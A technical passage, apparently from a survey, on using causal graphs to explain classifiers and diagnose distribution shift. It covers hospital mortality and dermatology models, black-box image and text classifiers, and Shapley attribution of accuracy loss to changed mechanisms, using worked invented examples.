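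The drawn graph had arrows from demographics to condition and image, and from condition to image. Arrows were added from the scenario to every node after testing, because Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even after weighting, and the images differed for patients with the same condition and demographics. Adding cases from Australian skin cancer clinics to the training data did not solve the problem, since the age gap was 4.3 points on the combined training sources and 11.4 points in Colombia.

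The second model used the first 24 hours of records to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Its data came from one Boston medical centre, so the scenarios were types of unit rather than different hospitals. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 17,641 patients from general units and tested it on 10,442 from cardiac units. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 78.6% to 79.7%, but the gap between men and women grew from about 1 percentage point to 2.7. The gap between age groups stayed near 7 points, although patients aged 45 to 64 were served relatively poorly in the general units and relatively well in the cardiac units.

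The tests detected direct effects of unit type on demographics, earlier illnesses and treatments, but not on laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or length of stay (p = 0.18). The last two results are weak evidence of stability because few patients in the two groups were comparable, which made the weights unstable. A classifier could predict the type of unit from a patient's demographics, illnesses and treatments with 87% accuracy. The researchers warn that their method can reveal problems but should not be used to certify that a mechanism is unchanged.

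The result did correctly predict that a common fix would fail in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions to equalize error rates between age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8 in those units but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units. An adjustment made in one scenario carries over reliably only in special cases, mainly when nothing but the demographics has changed.

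### What the learned and drawn graphs contributed

| | Singh and colleagues | Schrouff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows among medical variables | FCI inferred them from data | The researchers drew them |
| Arrows from the scenario | FCI inferred them from data | Independence tests located them |
| Level of detail | Individual measurements | Groups such as treatments or images |
| Main use | Finding features to investigate | Showing why a proposed repair would fail |

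The learned graph could identify individual measurements, such as temperature, without anyone having to specify how 14 clinical features affect one another. Schrouff and colleagues object that this approach works only for datasets with few variables. Their own health-record model had 59,351 features, which they could handle because the drawn graph grouped them into a few nodes. However, a hospital can't tell from an arrow into the "treatments" node which treatment to examine.

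An error in a drawn graph can also lead to the shift being located in the wrong place. The dermatology graph assumes that the disease causes the image, but the recorded diagnosis is a clinician's judgement. If clinicians relied mainly on the image, the arrow would run from image to diagnosis, and the tests would hold different variables fixed. A difference in disease rates between countries could then appear as a change in the images. Schrouff and colleagues say their graphs are purely illustrative and need validation before any medical use.

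Combining the approaches would help with both problems. Clinicians could fix the arrows they are sure of, such as those implied by the order of events, and let FCI infer the rest. They could then check whether the arrows from the hospital stay the same across plausible graphs.

### Patients and tests missing from the records

Neither kind of graph directly shows how patients came to be in the data. A hospital does not change a patient's age or race, so Singh and colleagues' arrows from hospital to these variables must reflect who goes there. In the Boston study, patients entered cardiac units because of their medical problems, but the variables did not include the reason for admission. Schrouff and colleagues consider that reason a main driver of all the other variables, so the arrows from "unit" partly stand for it.

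Selection can also change the relations between features. Suppose two hospitals serve identical populations in which 20% of patients have low blood pressure and, independently, 20% have low oxygen. Hospital A admits to intensive care only patients with at least one of these problems. Hospital B has spare beds and also admits half of the patients with neither. Among intensive-care patients with normal blood pressure, all at A have low oxygen, compared with a third at B.

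FCI allows for selection bias, but if the analyst requires every edge at the hospital variable to point away from it, the effect of the admission rule will look like an effect of the hospital on oxygen. The admission rule can also harm a mortality model if doctors select patients partly on frailty and nobody records it, because the risk of death given the model's features can then change. That risk stays the same if doctors select patients only on features in the model.

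Measurement and definitions can change. Scores on the Glasgow coma scale, which measures consciousness and is one of the SAPS II features, depend partly on who assesses the patient. COVID-19 did not have its own diagnosis code until April 2020, so earlier cases appear in records as pneumonia or respiratory distress. Butler and colleagues advise developers to trace such sources of variation case by case before choosing a fix.

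Forcing a model to ignore every difference between hospitals is a risky alternative. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* warns that it can suppress variation between demographic groups that matters for diagnosis. The survey also finds that researchers still evaluate causal methods mostly by predictive accuracy, which does not test whether the assumed causes are right.

Missing tests also cause problems because doctors do not order tests at random. Suppose a blood test averages 4 in the sickest 20% of patients and 1 in the rest. Hospital A tests everybody, while B, with the same number and mix of patients, tests only the sickest. The average of all recorded results is 2. If an analyst fills the gaps with this average, the mean becomes 2.4 at B but stays at 1.6 at A. FCI could then draw an arrow from the hospital to the test result, even though both hospitals have the same mix of patients.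 A model trained at A would also overestimate the risk of B's untested patients, because their results would be filled in as 2 when their true average is 1.

Singh and colleagues filled missing values with averages over the full dataset. Their conclusions did not change when they used medians or a decision tree, but all three methods replace a missing result without recording that the doctor chose not to order the test. An analyst could add a variable for whether each test took place. In the example, this would remove the misleading arrow only if the records also showed which patients were sickest, because severity determined who was tested at B. Schrouff and colleagues leave missing data and sampling bias to future work.

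## Image and text classifiers: putting the prediction itself in the graph

The mortality models took named inputs, such as age and temperature, each of which could be a variable in a causal graph. An image classifier takes pixels, and knowing that one pixel influenced the output explains very little. In addition, the graph FCI learned for the hospitals included patients' deaths but not the models' predictions, so it could not show which features the predictions depended on.

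In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020), Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser proposed a method that deals with both problems. The analyst describes each image by features that a person can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing, and adds the classifier's output to the graph as a prediction node. FCI then learns a partial ancestral graph from the features and predictions. The analyst does not need access to the classifier, so the method also works on proprietary systems. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2025.

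### Edges into the prediction node

The method always takes as background knowledge that the prediction causes none of the features, because a classifier's output cannot alter the image. Every edge between a feature and the prediction node $\hat Y$ therefore has an arrowhead at $\hat Y$, and only the mark at the feature's end can vary. As in the drone graphs, a tail means that the feature is a direct or indirect cause of the prediction, an arrowhead means that something outside the feature list affects both, and a circle means that either is possible. If there is no edge, the prediction is independent of the feature given some set of the other features.

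An arrow does not show how large the effect is, or whether the feature makes a given prediction more or less likely. FCI also usually needs another variable to establish a definite arrow, as it needed the weather to establish the arrow from ice to fuel use.

If the graph contained every pixel, no hidden common cause could link the pixels to the prediction, because the prediction is a function of the pixels alone. If the graph contains only a short list of named features, a hidden common cause is possible. For example, a bird's species determines its wings, tail and bill together. If a network looks only at the bill and the list omits bills, the predictions will still be correlated with wing shape. PC, which assumes no hidden common causes, would wrongly identify wing shape as a cause of the prediction. In the revised version of their paper, Sani and colleagues criticize earlier causal explanations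 of classifiers for making the same assumption.

### A simulation with a missing feature

In the 2020 version, Sani and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 simulated black-and-white images of bars, circles and rectangles. The probability of a positive label was 38% for images with neither a vertical bar nor a circle, 78% for those with a circle but no vertical bar, 88% for those with a vertical bar but no circle, and 98% for those with both. Horizontal bars and rectangles had no effect on the label, but circles and horizontal bars both made rectangles more common. A neural network trained on the pixels reached 81% accuracy on new images, about the best any classifier could do with labels this noisy.

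The researchers then left circles out of the feature list, as an annotator might. FCI correctly returned a possible-cause edge from vertical bars to the prediction, a double-headed edge between rectangles and the prediction, and no edge from horizontal bars. FCI could rule out rectangles as a cause because horizontal bars make rectangles more common. If rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would be correlated with it among images with the same vertical bars, but they were not. The double-headed edge also shows that the list lacks an important feature, in this case the circle.

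That warning depends on a weak correlation. If the network follows the best possible rule, it gives a positive label to 76% of images with a rectangle and 73% of those without. Even with 5,000 images, a test at the 5% level would miss this difference about four times in ten. FCI would then remove the edge, and the graph would contain no sign that a feature was missing.

### Birds and chest X-rays

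Sani and colleagues next applied the method to two networks trained on real images. To see how stable the edges were, they ran FCI on many resampled versions of each dataset and counted how often each feature came out as a cause or possible cause.

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,538 in nine groups of species | 120 with pneumonia, 119 controls |
| Named features | 26 | 7 |
| Accuracy on test images | 87% | 75% |
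| Resampled datasets | 50 | 100 |
| Most stable causes or possible causes | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) |

The researchers find the X-ray result reassuring because these three conditions are clinically relevant to pneumonia. But they chose controls whose radiology reports listed no findings, so all seven features are absent from every control image. Any image with an effusion must therefore come from a pneumonia patient. If the network recognized these patients by something else, such as a tube or cable in the picture, its predictions would still correlate with effusion. The three features that stood out could also be the most common findings, for which the tests have the most power.

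The bird result does not have this problem, but it too rests on plausibility. Sani and colleagues call their assessment subjective and say they have no expertise in birds or lungs. They suggest a proper check but did not carry it out. It would involve editing an image realistically, for example by adding an effusion to an X-ray, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

They also compared the graphs with two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, on a few example images. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and highlights the regions of the image that count for or against the prediction. SHAP assigns Shapley values to pixels. Both methods highlighted the bird's body or large parts of the lungs. Neither could separate wing shape from wing pattern, because the two features are properties of the same pixels, and neither could show what drives predictions across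 the whole dataset.

The comparison favours the graphs partly because FCI received human annotations, while the other two methods received only pixels. Shapley values for a model that predicts the network's output from the 26 bird features could also have separated wing shape from wing pattern. The graph's advantage over them is that it can distinguish features that cause the prediction from features linked to it by a hidden common cause.

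### Text classifiers with computed features

Annotating images is expensive, but software can compute many features of a text. Robeer, Bex and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis*, used this to apply the method to a language model that labels Reddit comments as positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. The model's accuracy was 73%. They described 5,027 test comments by 24 features, all but one of them computed:

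- **Task:** 13 features that could reasonably matter for sentiment, such as emojis, the number of words associated with joy, and valence, which is how pleasant the words are on average.
- **Robustness:** 6 features that ought to matter little, such as length, reading level and the use of capitals.
- **Fairness:** 5 features that could indicate bias, such as names, mentions of religion and gendered words.

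The researchers learned separate graphs for each group of features and for each label against the rest. With the task features, joy words and valence had arrows to the label "positive", while emojis had a double-headed edge with it. With the robustness features, the number of sentences had an arrow to "neutral". Developers can use this, because a forum with longer comments could receive more or fewer "neutral" labels regardless of sentiment. In a graph of all 24 features and all four labels, no fairness feature had an edge to the prediction.

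However, two of the graphs contradict each other, so at least one of their edges between valence and the prediction is wrong. In the graph of all the features, that edge is double-headed, which means that valence does not cause the prediction. The smaller graph implies that valence affects whether the model chooses "positive", and if it does, it must also affect which of the four labels the model chooses.

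Robeer and colleagues propose two numerical checks that do not require knowing the true graph. One measures how well a random forest, a standard prediction method, can predict the classifier's labels from the named features. For "positive" with all 24 features, the forest's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 59.8%. Calling every comment positive would score 55.5%, because the classifier labelled 1,932 of the 5,027 comments positive. Robeer and colleagues nevertheless describe the features as "very informative" for this label. For "neutral", the forest scored 32.3%, while calling every comment neutral would score 47.0%. These comparisons are rough because the forest was not designed to maximize F1, but the features appear to leave most of the classifier's behaviour unexplained.

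The other check compares each graph with a majority vote over five graphs learned from random 80% samples of the data. Average agreement was 0.988 out of 1. The score counts only whether an edge exists and ignores its arrowheads, which distinguish causes from correlates. It also averages over every pair of variables. The largest graph has 300 pairs, so its score of 0.98 allows about six disagreements, while the prediction node has only five edges in total.

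### Direct causes among the classifier's own inputs

Hidden common causes stop being a concern if the recorded features are exactly the classifier's inputs, as in the mortality models. Chen and Bhatia (2025), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, first posted in December 2024, study this case. They define an input $X$ as a direct cause of the prediction if changing it while holding all the other inputs fixed can change the prediction's distribution. If every combination of inputs can occur, this is equivalent to

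$$\hat Y \not\perp X \mid \text{all other inputs},$$

which means that the prediction still depends on $X$ after conditioning on everything else. Observational data are then enough to find the direct causes.

Testing this condition directly is impractical with many inputs, because most of their combinations would never appear in the data. Chen and Bhatia therefore offer two alternative assumptions that allow smaller tests. Canonicity requires the independences in the data to match those of some causal graph exactly. Weak faithfulness requires the prediction to depend on each direct cause no matter which other inputs the analyst conditions on. Under either assumption, the direct causes are the smallest set of inputs that makes the prediction independent of the rest. Under weak faithfulness, the algorithm only has to search for the neighbours of the prediction node.

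Under canonicity, another rule lets the algorithm skip some tests. Suppose a drone classifier's predictions depend on payload, and payload is independent of temperature and humidity taken together. Then conditioning on temperature and humidity cannot make payload and prediction independent, so the algorithm doesn't need to test whether it does. The rule never changes the result if the tests are correct, and for some families of graphs it reduces the number of tests from exponential to roughly cubic in the number of inputs.

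In simulations with 100 variables, 100,000 records and ten direct causes, the rule cut the number of tests from 4,309 to 2,142 and the running time from 6.5 to 3.0 seconds. Accuracy stayed at about 85%. Without weak faithfulness, the gain was much smaller, and the number of tests fell by only 7% in the densest graphs. The accuracy figures are somewhat generous because, when an algorithm returned too many causes, the researchers kept only as many as there really were, a number that a user would not know.

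*Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) also learns only the part of the graph around the prediction, so the method's running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Anyone who can run the classifier can more simply change one input and see whether the prediction changes. Learning direct causes from data is mainly useful to people who have only a record of past predictions.

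### Comparing the edges between scenarios

To diagnose a shift, an analyst could learn a graph for each operating scenario, with the prediction as a node, and compare the edges into that node. None of these studies did this. Sani et al. and Robeer et al. used one dataset per classifier, and Chen and Bhatia used only simulated data.

The classifier computes the same function in every scenario, so a genuine change in an edge must come from the inputs. Either the recorded features vary differently, or their relation to unrecorded features has changed.

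Sani and colleagues mention research in which markings on photographs of skin lesions affected how often a commercial classifier called the lesions cancerous. In an invented example, a classifier responds strongly to ink markings and ignores the shape of a mole's border. Doctors at clinic A mostly mark moles with irregular borders, while doctors at clinic B mark half of all moles regardless of border shape.

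| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular moles with ink | 80% | 50% |
| Regular moles with ink | 20% | 50% |
| Marked moles classified as cancer | 90% | 90% |
| Unmarked moles classified as cancer | 10% | 10% |
| Irregular moles classified as cancer | 74% | 50% |
| Regular moles classified as cancer | 26% | 50% |

If the feature list includes borders but not ink, FCI will find an edge between border and prediction at A and none at B. From A's graph alone, a developer might conclude that the classifier uses borders, as a dermatologist would. The edge is technically correct, because irregular borders lead doctors to add ink and ink leads the classifier to predict cancer. But the effect depends on the doctors' habits, so it disappears at a clinic where those habits differ.

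Pooling the clinics and adding a context variable gives a more sensitive test. A fixed classifier can respond to the clinic only through the image. If the prediction still depends on the clinic after conditioning on the named features, the list must omit something relevant or record it too coarsely. Here, the classifier has a 74% chance of predicting cancer for an irregular mole at A and a 50% chance at B, so the test would detect that something is missing. Once the analyst adds ink to the list, the prediction no longer depends on the clinic. The test would not detect a missing feature that had the same relation to the named ones at both clinics.

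An edge can disappear even when the classifier still uses the feature. If a bird classifier relies on wing pattern, the graph will show no edge between wing pattern and the prediction at a site where every bird has the same pattern. Sampling error can also remove an edge, so the analyst should resample the data within each scenario, as Sani and colleagues did. If an edge appears in 90% of resampled datasets at one clinic and 20% at another, that is better evidence of a change than a difference between a single graph from each clinic.

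Relationships between variables can also change while the edges stay the same. If doctors at A began to mark 70% of irregular moles and 30% of regular ones, the edge would remain, but the share of irregular moles classified as cancer would fall from 74% to 66%. The classifier could also become less accurate because a new clinic sees a kind of cancer that looks different, even if the predictions still depended on ink and borders in the same way. To detect that, the analyst would have to include the true diagnosis in the graph as well as the prediction.

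The comparison is simpler when all of a classifier's inputs are recorded. Chen and Bhatia showed that the direct causes of a prediction depend only on the classifier's function, as long as every combination of inputs can occur. A changed edge therefore suggests that some combinations are absent from one scenario, or that a test gave a wrong result.

### Choosing the features

All of these conclusions depend on the list of features, and a longer list is not always better. The bird photographs came with 312 yes/no attributes, many of which rarely or never occur together, so Sani and colleagues merged them into 26. Adding features also slows learning. Robeer and colleagues' graphs took an average of 2.4 seconds to learn with 13 features and 220 seconds with 24.

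Merging values can create false edges. Suppose a text classifier responds only to the exact length of a comment, and the analyst records length as "short" or "long". Among the long comments, the longest contain the most joy words and also receive different predictions, so joy words will seem to matter even after conditioning on recorded length. The independence tests also cannot separate the effects of features that determine one another. Sani and colleagues assume that the list contains no such features.

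They also looked for ways to extract features automatically and found none suitable. In their experience, the more a method learns features from the data, the less likely a person is to understand them. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) learns its features as a set of hidden factors that generate the images. Some of these factors influence the classifier's output. The method needs no annotations, but somebody still has to work out what each factor represents. It also makes the factors independent of one another, so they cannot represent connections between real features such as ink and borders.

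In *CHIME*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (dated 2020, although it cites work from 2022), Biswas instead paid crowd workers to name the objects, colours and shapes in the regions that mattered most to an image classifier. He then built causal graphs, either from a fixed template or with a pairwise discovery algorithm, and estimated each concept's effect on the prediction. To test the method, he trained networks on pictures of kitchen utensils with deliberate biases, such as black backgrounds for dinner cutlery.

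The results were mixed. With the template, black had the second-largest estimated effect on one network's "dinner cutlery" predictions, as it should. But for another network, trained on images with a shape bias, neither kind of graph recovered the shapes. The two kinds of graph often ranked the leading concepts differently. Naming was also a problem. Workers used "spoon", "teaspoon" and "tablespoon" as separate concepts, and a few of the fish slices were named "guitar keychain". Only one worker described each image, so the data cannot show how often two people would choose the same words. To compare scenarios, an analyst should have the same people annotate a mixture of images from all of them. Otherwise, a difference in naming could look like a changed edge.

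## Dividing a loss of accuracy among the mechanisms that changed

Comparing a classifier's graph between two scenarios can show which dependences changed, but not how much each change reduced accuracy. When several mechanisms change at once, developers need to know which contributed most to the loss. Attribution methods write the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms, replace the training scenario's mechanisms with the new scenario's, and measure how performance changes with each replacement. Most of these methods assume the causal graph is known.

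### A base where two mechanisms changed

In an invented example, a classifier predicts failure for every drone flight with ice and success for all others. It moves to a new base with colder weather, sturdier drones and harder targets.

| | Training base | New base |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with ice | 20% | 40% |
| Success rate without ice | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Success rate with ice | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The causal graph has a single arrow, from ice to success, so the joint distribution is P(ice) × P(success | ice). Both factors have changed, and accuracy has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70. To divide the loss of 0.20 between them, we also need the accuracy at two imaginary bases, each with a different one of the factors changed.

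| Frequency of ice | Success rates given ice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training base | Training base | 0.90 |
| New base | Training base | 0.84 |
| Training base | New base | 0.80 |
| New base | New base | 0.70 |

In the second row, for example, the classifier correctly classifies 96% of flights without ice and 66% of those with ice, so its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.84.

The accuracy lost to each change depends on which comes first. If the frequency of ice changes first, accuracy falls by 0.06, and the new success rates then lower it by another 0.14. In the other order, each change lowers accuracy by 0.10. Extra ice does more harm in the second case because the classifier has already become worse at flights with ice. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders, which gives ice a share of (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08 and the success mechanism a share of (0.14 + 0.10)/2 =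 0.12.

Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The feature-importance scores in the first section use it with features as the players, whereas here the players are mechanisms. For $n$ mechanisms, the share of mechanism $d$ is

$$\phi_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{d\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other mechanisms and $v(S)$ is the change in performance when only the mechanisms in $S$ change. The shares always add up to the total change. A mechanism gets a share of zero if swapping it never affects performance, and two mechanisms with the same effect in every combination get equal shares. A share can also have the opposite sign to the total, because some changes make a classifier more accurate.

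*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that takes less computation, changing the mechanisms only once, in causal order. It would attribute a loss of 0.06 to ice and 0.14 to the success mechanism. The two changes lower accuracy by 0.06 and 0.10 on their own. The remaining 0.04 is lost only when they occur together, and any way of dividing it is a convention, so neither division is more correct than the other.

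### Changes in the data and changes in accuracy

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, introduced the method of swapping mechanisms to explain changes in data. They measure the change in the whole joint distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as the new data become less probable under the old distribution. With $P$ for the old distribution and $\tilde P$ for the new one, the divergence splits into one term per mechanism:

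$$D(\tilde P \,\|\, P) = \sum_j D\bigl(\tilde P(x_j \mid \text{parents}) \,\|\, P(x_j \mid \text{parents})\bigr).$$

Averaging over orders is unnecessary here, but it is needed to explain why a single variable changed, such as the average income or the rate of success. Budhathoki and colleagues use Shapley values for this.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to changes in a model's performance, because a small change in the data may severely reduce a particular model's performance even when a large one has no effect. In the drone example, the answer depends heavily on which quantity the analyst divides among the mechanisms.

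| Quantity | Total change | Share of ice | Share of the success mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.181 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Success rate | −0.056 | −0.092 | +0.036 |
| Accuracy | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Ice changed more than the success mechanism, as measured by KL divergence, and is also why fewer missions succeed. The new success mechanism slightly offsets that drop because the sturdier drones cope better with ice. But it reduces accuracy more than the extra ice does, because the classifier still predicts failure for every flight with ice, and 60% of those flights now succeed.

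### Estimating the imaginary combinations

Nobody has records from a base with the new frequency of ice and the old success rates. Zhang and colleagues estimate the classifier's accuracy at such a base by importance weighting, the technique from the section on learning one graph from several scenarios. They weight the training records to resemble the combination of interest and compute the classifier's accuracy on the weighted records, without retraining it.

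To change only the frequency of ice, an analyst gives each flight with ice a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2 and each flight without ice a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. To change only the success mechanism, the analyst chooses weights based on both ice and outcome. Without ice, a successful flight gets a weight of 0.90/0.96 = 0.94 and a failed one gets 0.10/0.04 = 2.5. To change both mechanisms, the analyst multiplies the two weights.

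With many variables, or with images, these ratios are hard to calculate directly, so Zhang and colleagues train additional classifiers to predict whether a record comes from the training scenario or the new one. If both bases have equal numbers of records, two-thirds of the flights with ice come from the new base. The odds are therefore 2 to 1, which matches the weight of 2. For a mechanism with parents, Zhang and colleagues divide the odds given the variable and its parents by the odds given the parents alone.

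The number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism, so six mechanisms have 64. Larger graphs need approximations. The method also needs outcomes from the new scenario, which may take months to arrive.

### Shares and repairs

A mechanism's share of the loss can differ from the accuracy that a repair would restore. At the new base, 60% of flights with ice succeed, so a retrained classifier would predict success for every flight and be right 78% of the time. Retraining therefore recovers 0.08, although the success mechanism's share is 0.12. Ice has a share of 0.08 because flights with ice are harder to predict. Reweighting the training data to match the new frequency of ice recovers none of this loss, because the classifier already makes the best possible predictions for the training base's success rates.

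In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. They reproduce both on older data with known outcomes, which lets them estimate the model's current performance and how much fixing the faults would help without waiting for new outcomes. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating population changes from faults generally improved both estimates.

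### Experiments with planted shifts

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on several datasets in which they had deliberately changed particular mechanisms. One dataset contained images of handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with their label. When the researchers changed that correlation, a standard neural network lost accuracy, and the method correctly attributed the loss to the mechanism for colour given label. For a network trained not to rely on colour, the method attributed almost no loss to that mechanism.

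A harder test used artificial photographs of faces and a network that classified them by gender. The researchers changed between one and six of nine mechanisms, such as how often people of each gender wear lipstick, and checked whether the method gave the largest shares to the changed mechanisms. It found the right one whenever only one had changed. With two changes it found 72% of them on average, and with three to six it found 85% to 93%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers gave it the number of changed mechanisms and left out trials in which accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Picking six of the nine mechanisms at random would find two-thirds of the changed ones on average when six had changed. However, the scoring can also penalize correct answers, because some changes barely affect the network and should receive a share close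 to zero, which counts as a mistake.

For a more realistic case, Zhang and colleagues used the same intensive-care database as Singh and colleagues. They trained a mortality model at four hospitals in the Midwest and applied it to four in the South, where only 250 patients were available. Earlier research had found little loss of performance in this setting, so they artificially skewed the training set toward younger patients. The model's Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method assigned 0.0108 of the increase, or 29.5%, to age.

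The researchers then added older Midwestern patients to the training data. Retraining improved the model's performance in the South by 10.8% and shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients or on both regions together. The experiment shows that the attribution can lead to a useful repair, but the researchers knew in advance that age had changed. They did not test a repair for the remaining 70% of the loss, part of which the method assigned to vital signs given age and demographics.

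They also examined a tumour classifier for microscope images from five hospitals. Because pathologists label the images by looking at them, the assumed graph has an arrow from image to label. They attributed most of the lost accuracy to differences in the images and little to differences in labelling. This agrees with other research in which adapting models to the new images improved their performance, but nobody knows the true division.

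### Annotators and scanners

The same question matters when a model outlines something in an image, because experts often disagree about where the outline should be. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) studied models that mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Their data covered 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. They drew the causal graph themselves. In it, the scanner affects the image, and the image and the annotator both affect the marked outline.

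In one experiment, they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's. In the other, they trained on data from three centres and tested on the fourth. They measured performance by the F1 score and the Dice score, which is 1 if the model's outline coincides with the annotator's and 0 if the two do not overlap. The table gives the mean contributions to the performance loss, in percentages, and their spread.

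| Experiment | Mechanism | Dice score | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New annotator | Annotation | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 12.8 ± 14.8 |
| New annotator | Image acquisition | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 5.8 ± 12.3 |
| New centre | Annotation | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 8.4 ± 9.8 |
| New centre | Image acquisition | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 14.2 ± 12.9 |

In both experiments, the mechanism the researchers meant to change has the larger mean share of the loss. They recommend standardizing annotation when institutions annotate differently, and harmonizing scanners when a model moves to new equipment. This advice is sensible in general, but the averages are a weak guide to any one case because most of the spreads exceed the means, and some pairs of annotators differed far more than others.

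The smaller shares are also hard to interpret. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that annotators may have labelled different patients or changed their habits over time, in which case the mechanisms did not change in isolation. With 53 patients, errors in the weights could produce similar results. The attribution covers only annotation and acquisition, so if patients at the fourth centre had more or larger lesions, the method would probably count this as a difference between scanners. The researchers recommend running synthetic experiments with known answers next.

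### How a reversed arrow moves the blame

Suppose a disease causes a positive test result in 70% of patients who have it, and 5% of patients without it also test positive. A classifier predicts disease whenever the test is positive. At a new hospital, the share of patients with the disease rises from 10% to 50%, and the test works as before. Accuracy falls from 0.925 to 0.825 because the classifier misses more cases.

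With the correct graph, disease → test, only the frequency of the disease has changed, and that change accounts for the whole loss of 0.10. If the analyst draws the arrow the other way, the mechanisms become P(test) and P(disease | test), and both have changed.

| Assumed graph | Mechanism | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Disease → test | Frequency of the disease | 0.100 |
| Disease → test | Test result given disease | 0.000 |
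| Test → disease | Frequency of positive tests | 0.024 |
| Test → disease | Disease given test result | 0.076 |

The change in this example is a label shift like the one in the first section, so knowing the new disease rate is enough to correct the predictions. But the reversed graph attributes three-quarters of the loss to a change in how likely disease is given a test result. An analyst who trusts that graph might check the test equipment or collect thousands of new diagnoses instead.

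Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where only the outcome's mechanism changed. The correct graph assigned none of the loss to the inputs, while the reversed graph assigned some to both of its mechanisms. They think the second result may still be meaningful but is less succinct. The problem is more serious in the hospital example, because the extra mechanism leads to the wrong repair.

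Perry and colleagues' result for two variables applies here, so data from both hospitals can reveal the error. It would not apply if the new hospital also used a less sensitive test, because both mechanisms would change whichever way the arrow pointed.

Errors about which arrows exist can matter less than errors about their direction. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues point out that the analyst needs only a causal order, in which causes come before effects. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable's mechanism stays the same when the analyst conditions on earlier non-parents as well as its parents. Tiers of background knowledge like those in the AIR tool therefore supply much of what attribution requires. However, conditioning on the unnecessary variables makes the weights harder to estimate.

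Conditioning a variable on its own effects can make the shares noisy, as happened in another simulation when Zhang and colleagues conditioned each variable on all the others. Ignoring a variable's parents also caused errors. When the link between label and colour changed in the digit images, each colour was still as common as before, so a method that treated each variable separately attributed none of the loss to colour.

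### Attributions from learned graphs

Budhathoki and colleagues used a partly learned graph to study why more men than women earned over $50,000 in US census data from 1994. They ran the PC algorithm on education, occupation and income, kept the edges it found, and directed them by hand from education to occupation and income, and from occupation to income. They attributed almost all of the difference in income to the mechanism for occupation given education.

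Quintas-Martinez and colleagues assumed the same graph for hourly wages in 2015, when the women in their sample earned $7.91 an hour less than the men on average. Women were slightly better educated, which narrowed the gap, while differences in occupation widened it by a little more. They attributed most of the gap to the mechanism for wages given education and occupation. The two studies differ in period, income measure and estimation method, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they show how much the result can vary even when the graph stays the same.

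In both cases, an unrecorded variable could be part of the explanation. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues mention work experience, which census data do not include. Its influence would appear in the mechanism for wages even if employers set wages the same way for men and women with the same experience.

For the mortality model, Zhang and colleagues drew a graph informed by the one Singh and colleagues learned with FCI, and grouped the measurements into six nodes. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) applies Budhathoki and colleagues' method to a fully learned DAG, but uses it to explain how a system moves between two states rather than why a classifier loses accuracy.

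None of these studies measures how much the shares change when a learned graph replaces a graph known to be true. Budhathoki and colleagues leave robustness to a wrong graph as an open question and warn that if the graph cannot be identified from the data, the shares cannot be either. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still describes the method as starting from a "correctly assumed causal graph". An analyst with an equivalence class of graphs could compute the shares for each graph and act only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

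### Rare cases and unstable weights

As in its earlier uses, weighting cannot make up for a kind of case that is missing from the training data, and it gives unreliable estimates when the training data contain only a few such cases. Suppose 1% of 1,000 training flights had ice and 50% of flights at the new base do. The ten training flights with ice each get a weight of 50 and together represent half of the new base's flights. The weighted average is then about as precise as an unweighted average of 40 flights.

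Several moderate weights can also multiply into a large one when many mechanisms change together. Zhang and colleagues measured the resulting errors in a simulation where the outcome mechanism's true share was 0.17. With 1,000 records, the typical error was about 0.18, so the estimate was close to useless. The error fell to about 0.12 with 10,000 records and 0.04 with 50,000. These results are a reason to doubt the exact shares in the mortality study, which had only 250 patients from the South.

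Quintas-Martinez and colleagues reduce the problem by combining weighting with regression, as the doubly robust estimators in the section on AIR do. For two mechanisms, let $g(x)$ be a model of the average outcome in the old scenario and $a(x)$ the estimated weight. The average outcome with new inputs and the old outcome mechanism is then

$$E_{\text{new}}[g(X)] + E_{\text{old}}\bigl[a(X)\,(Y - g(X))\bigr].$$

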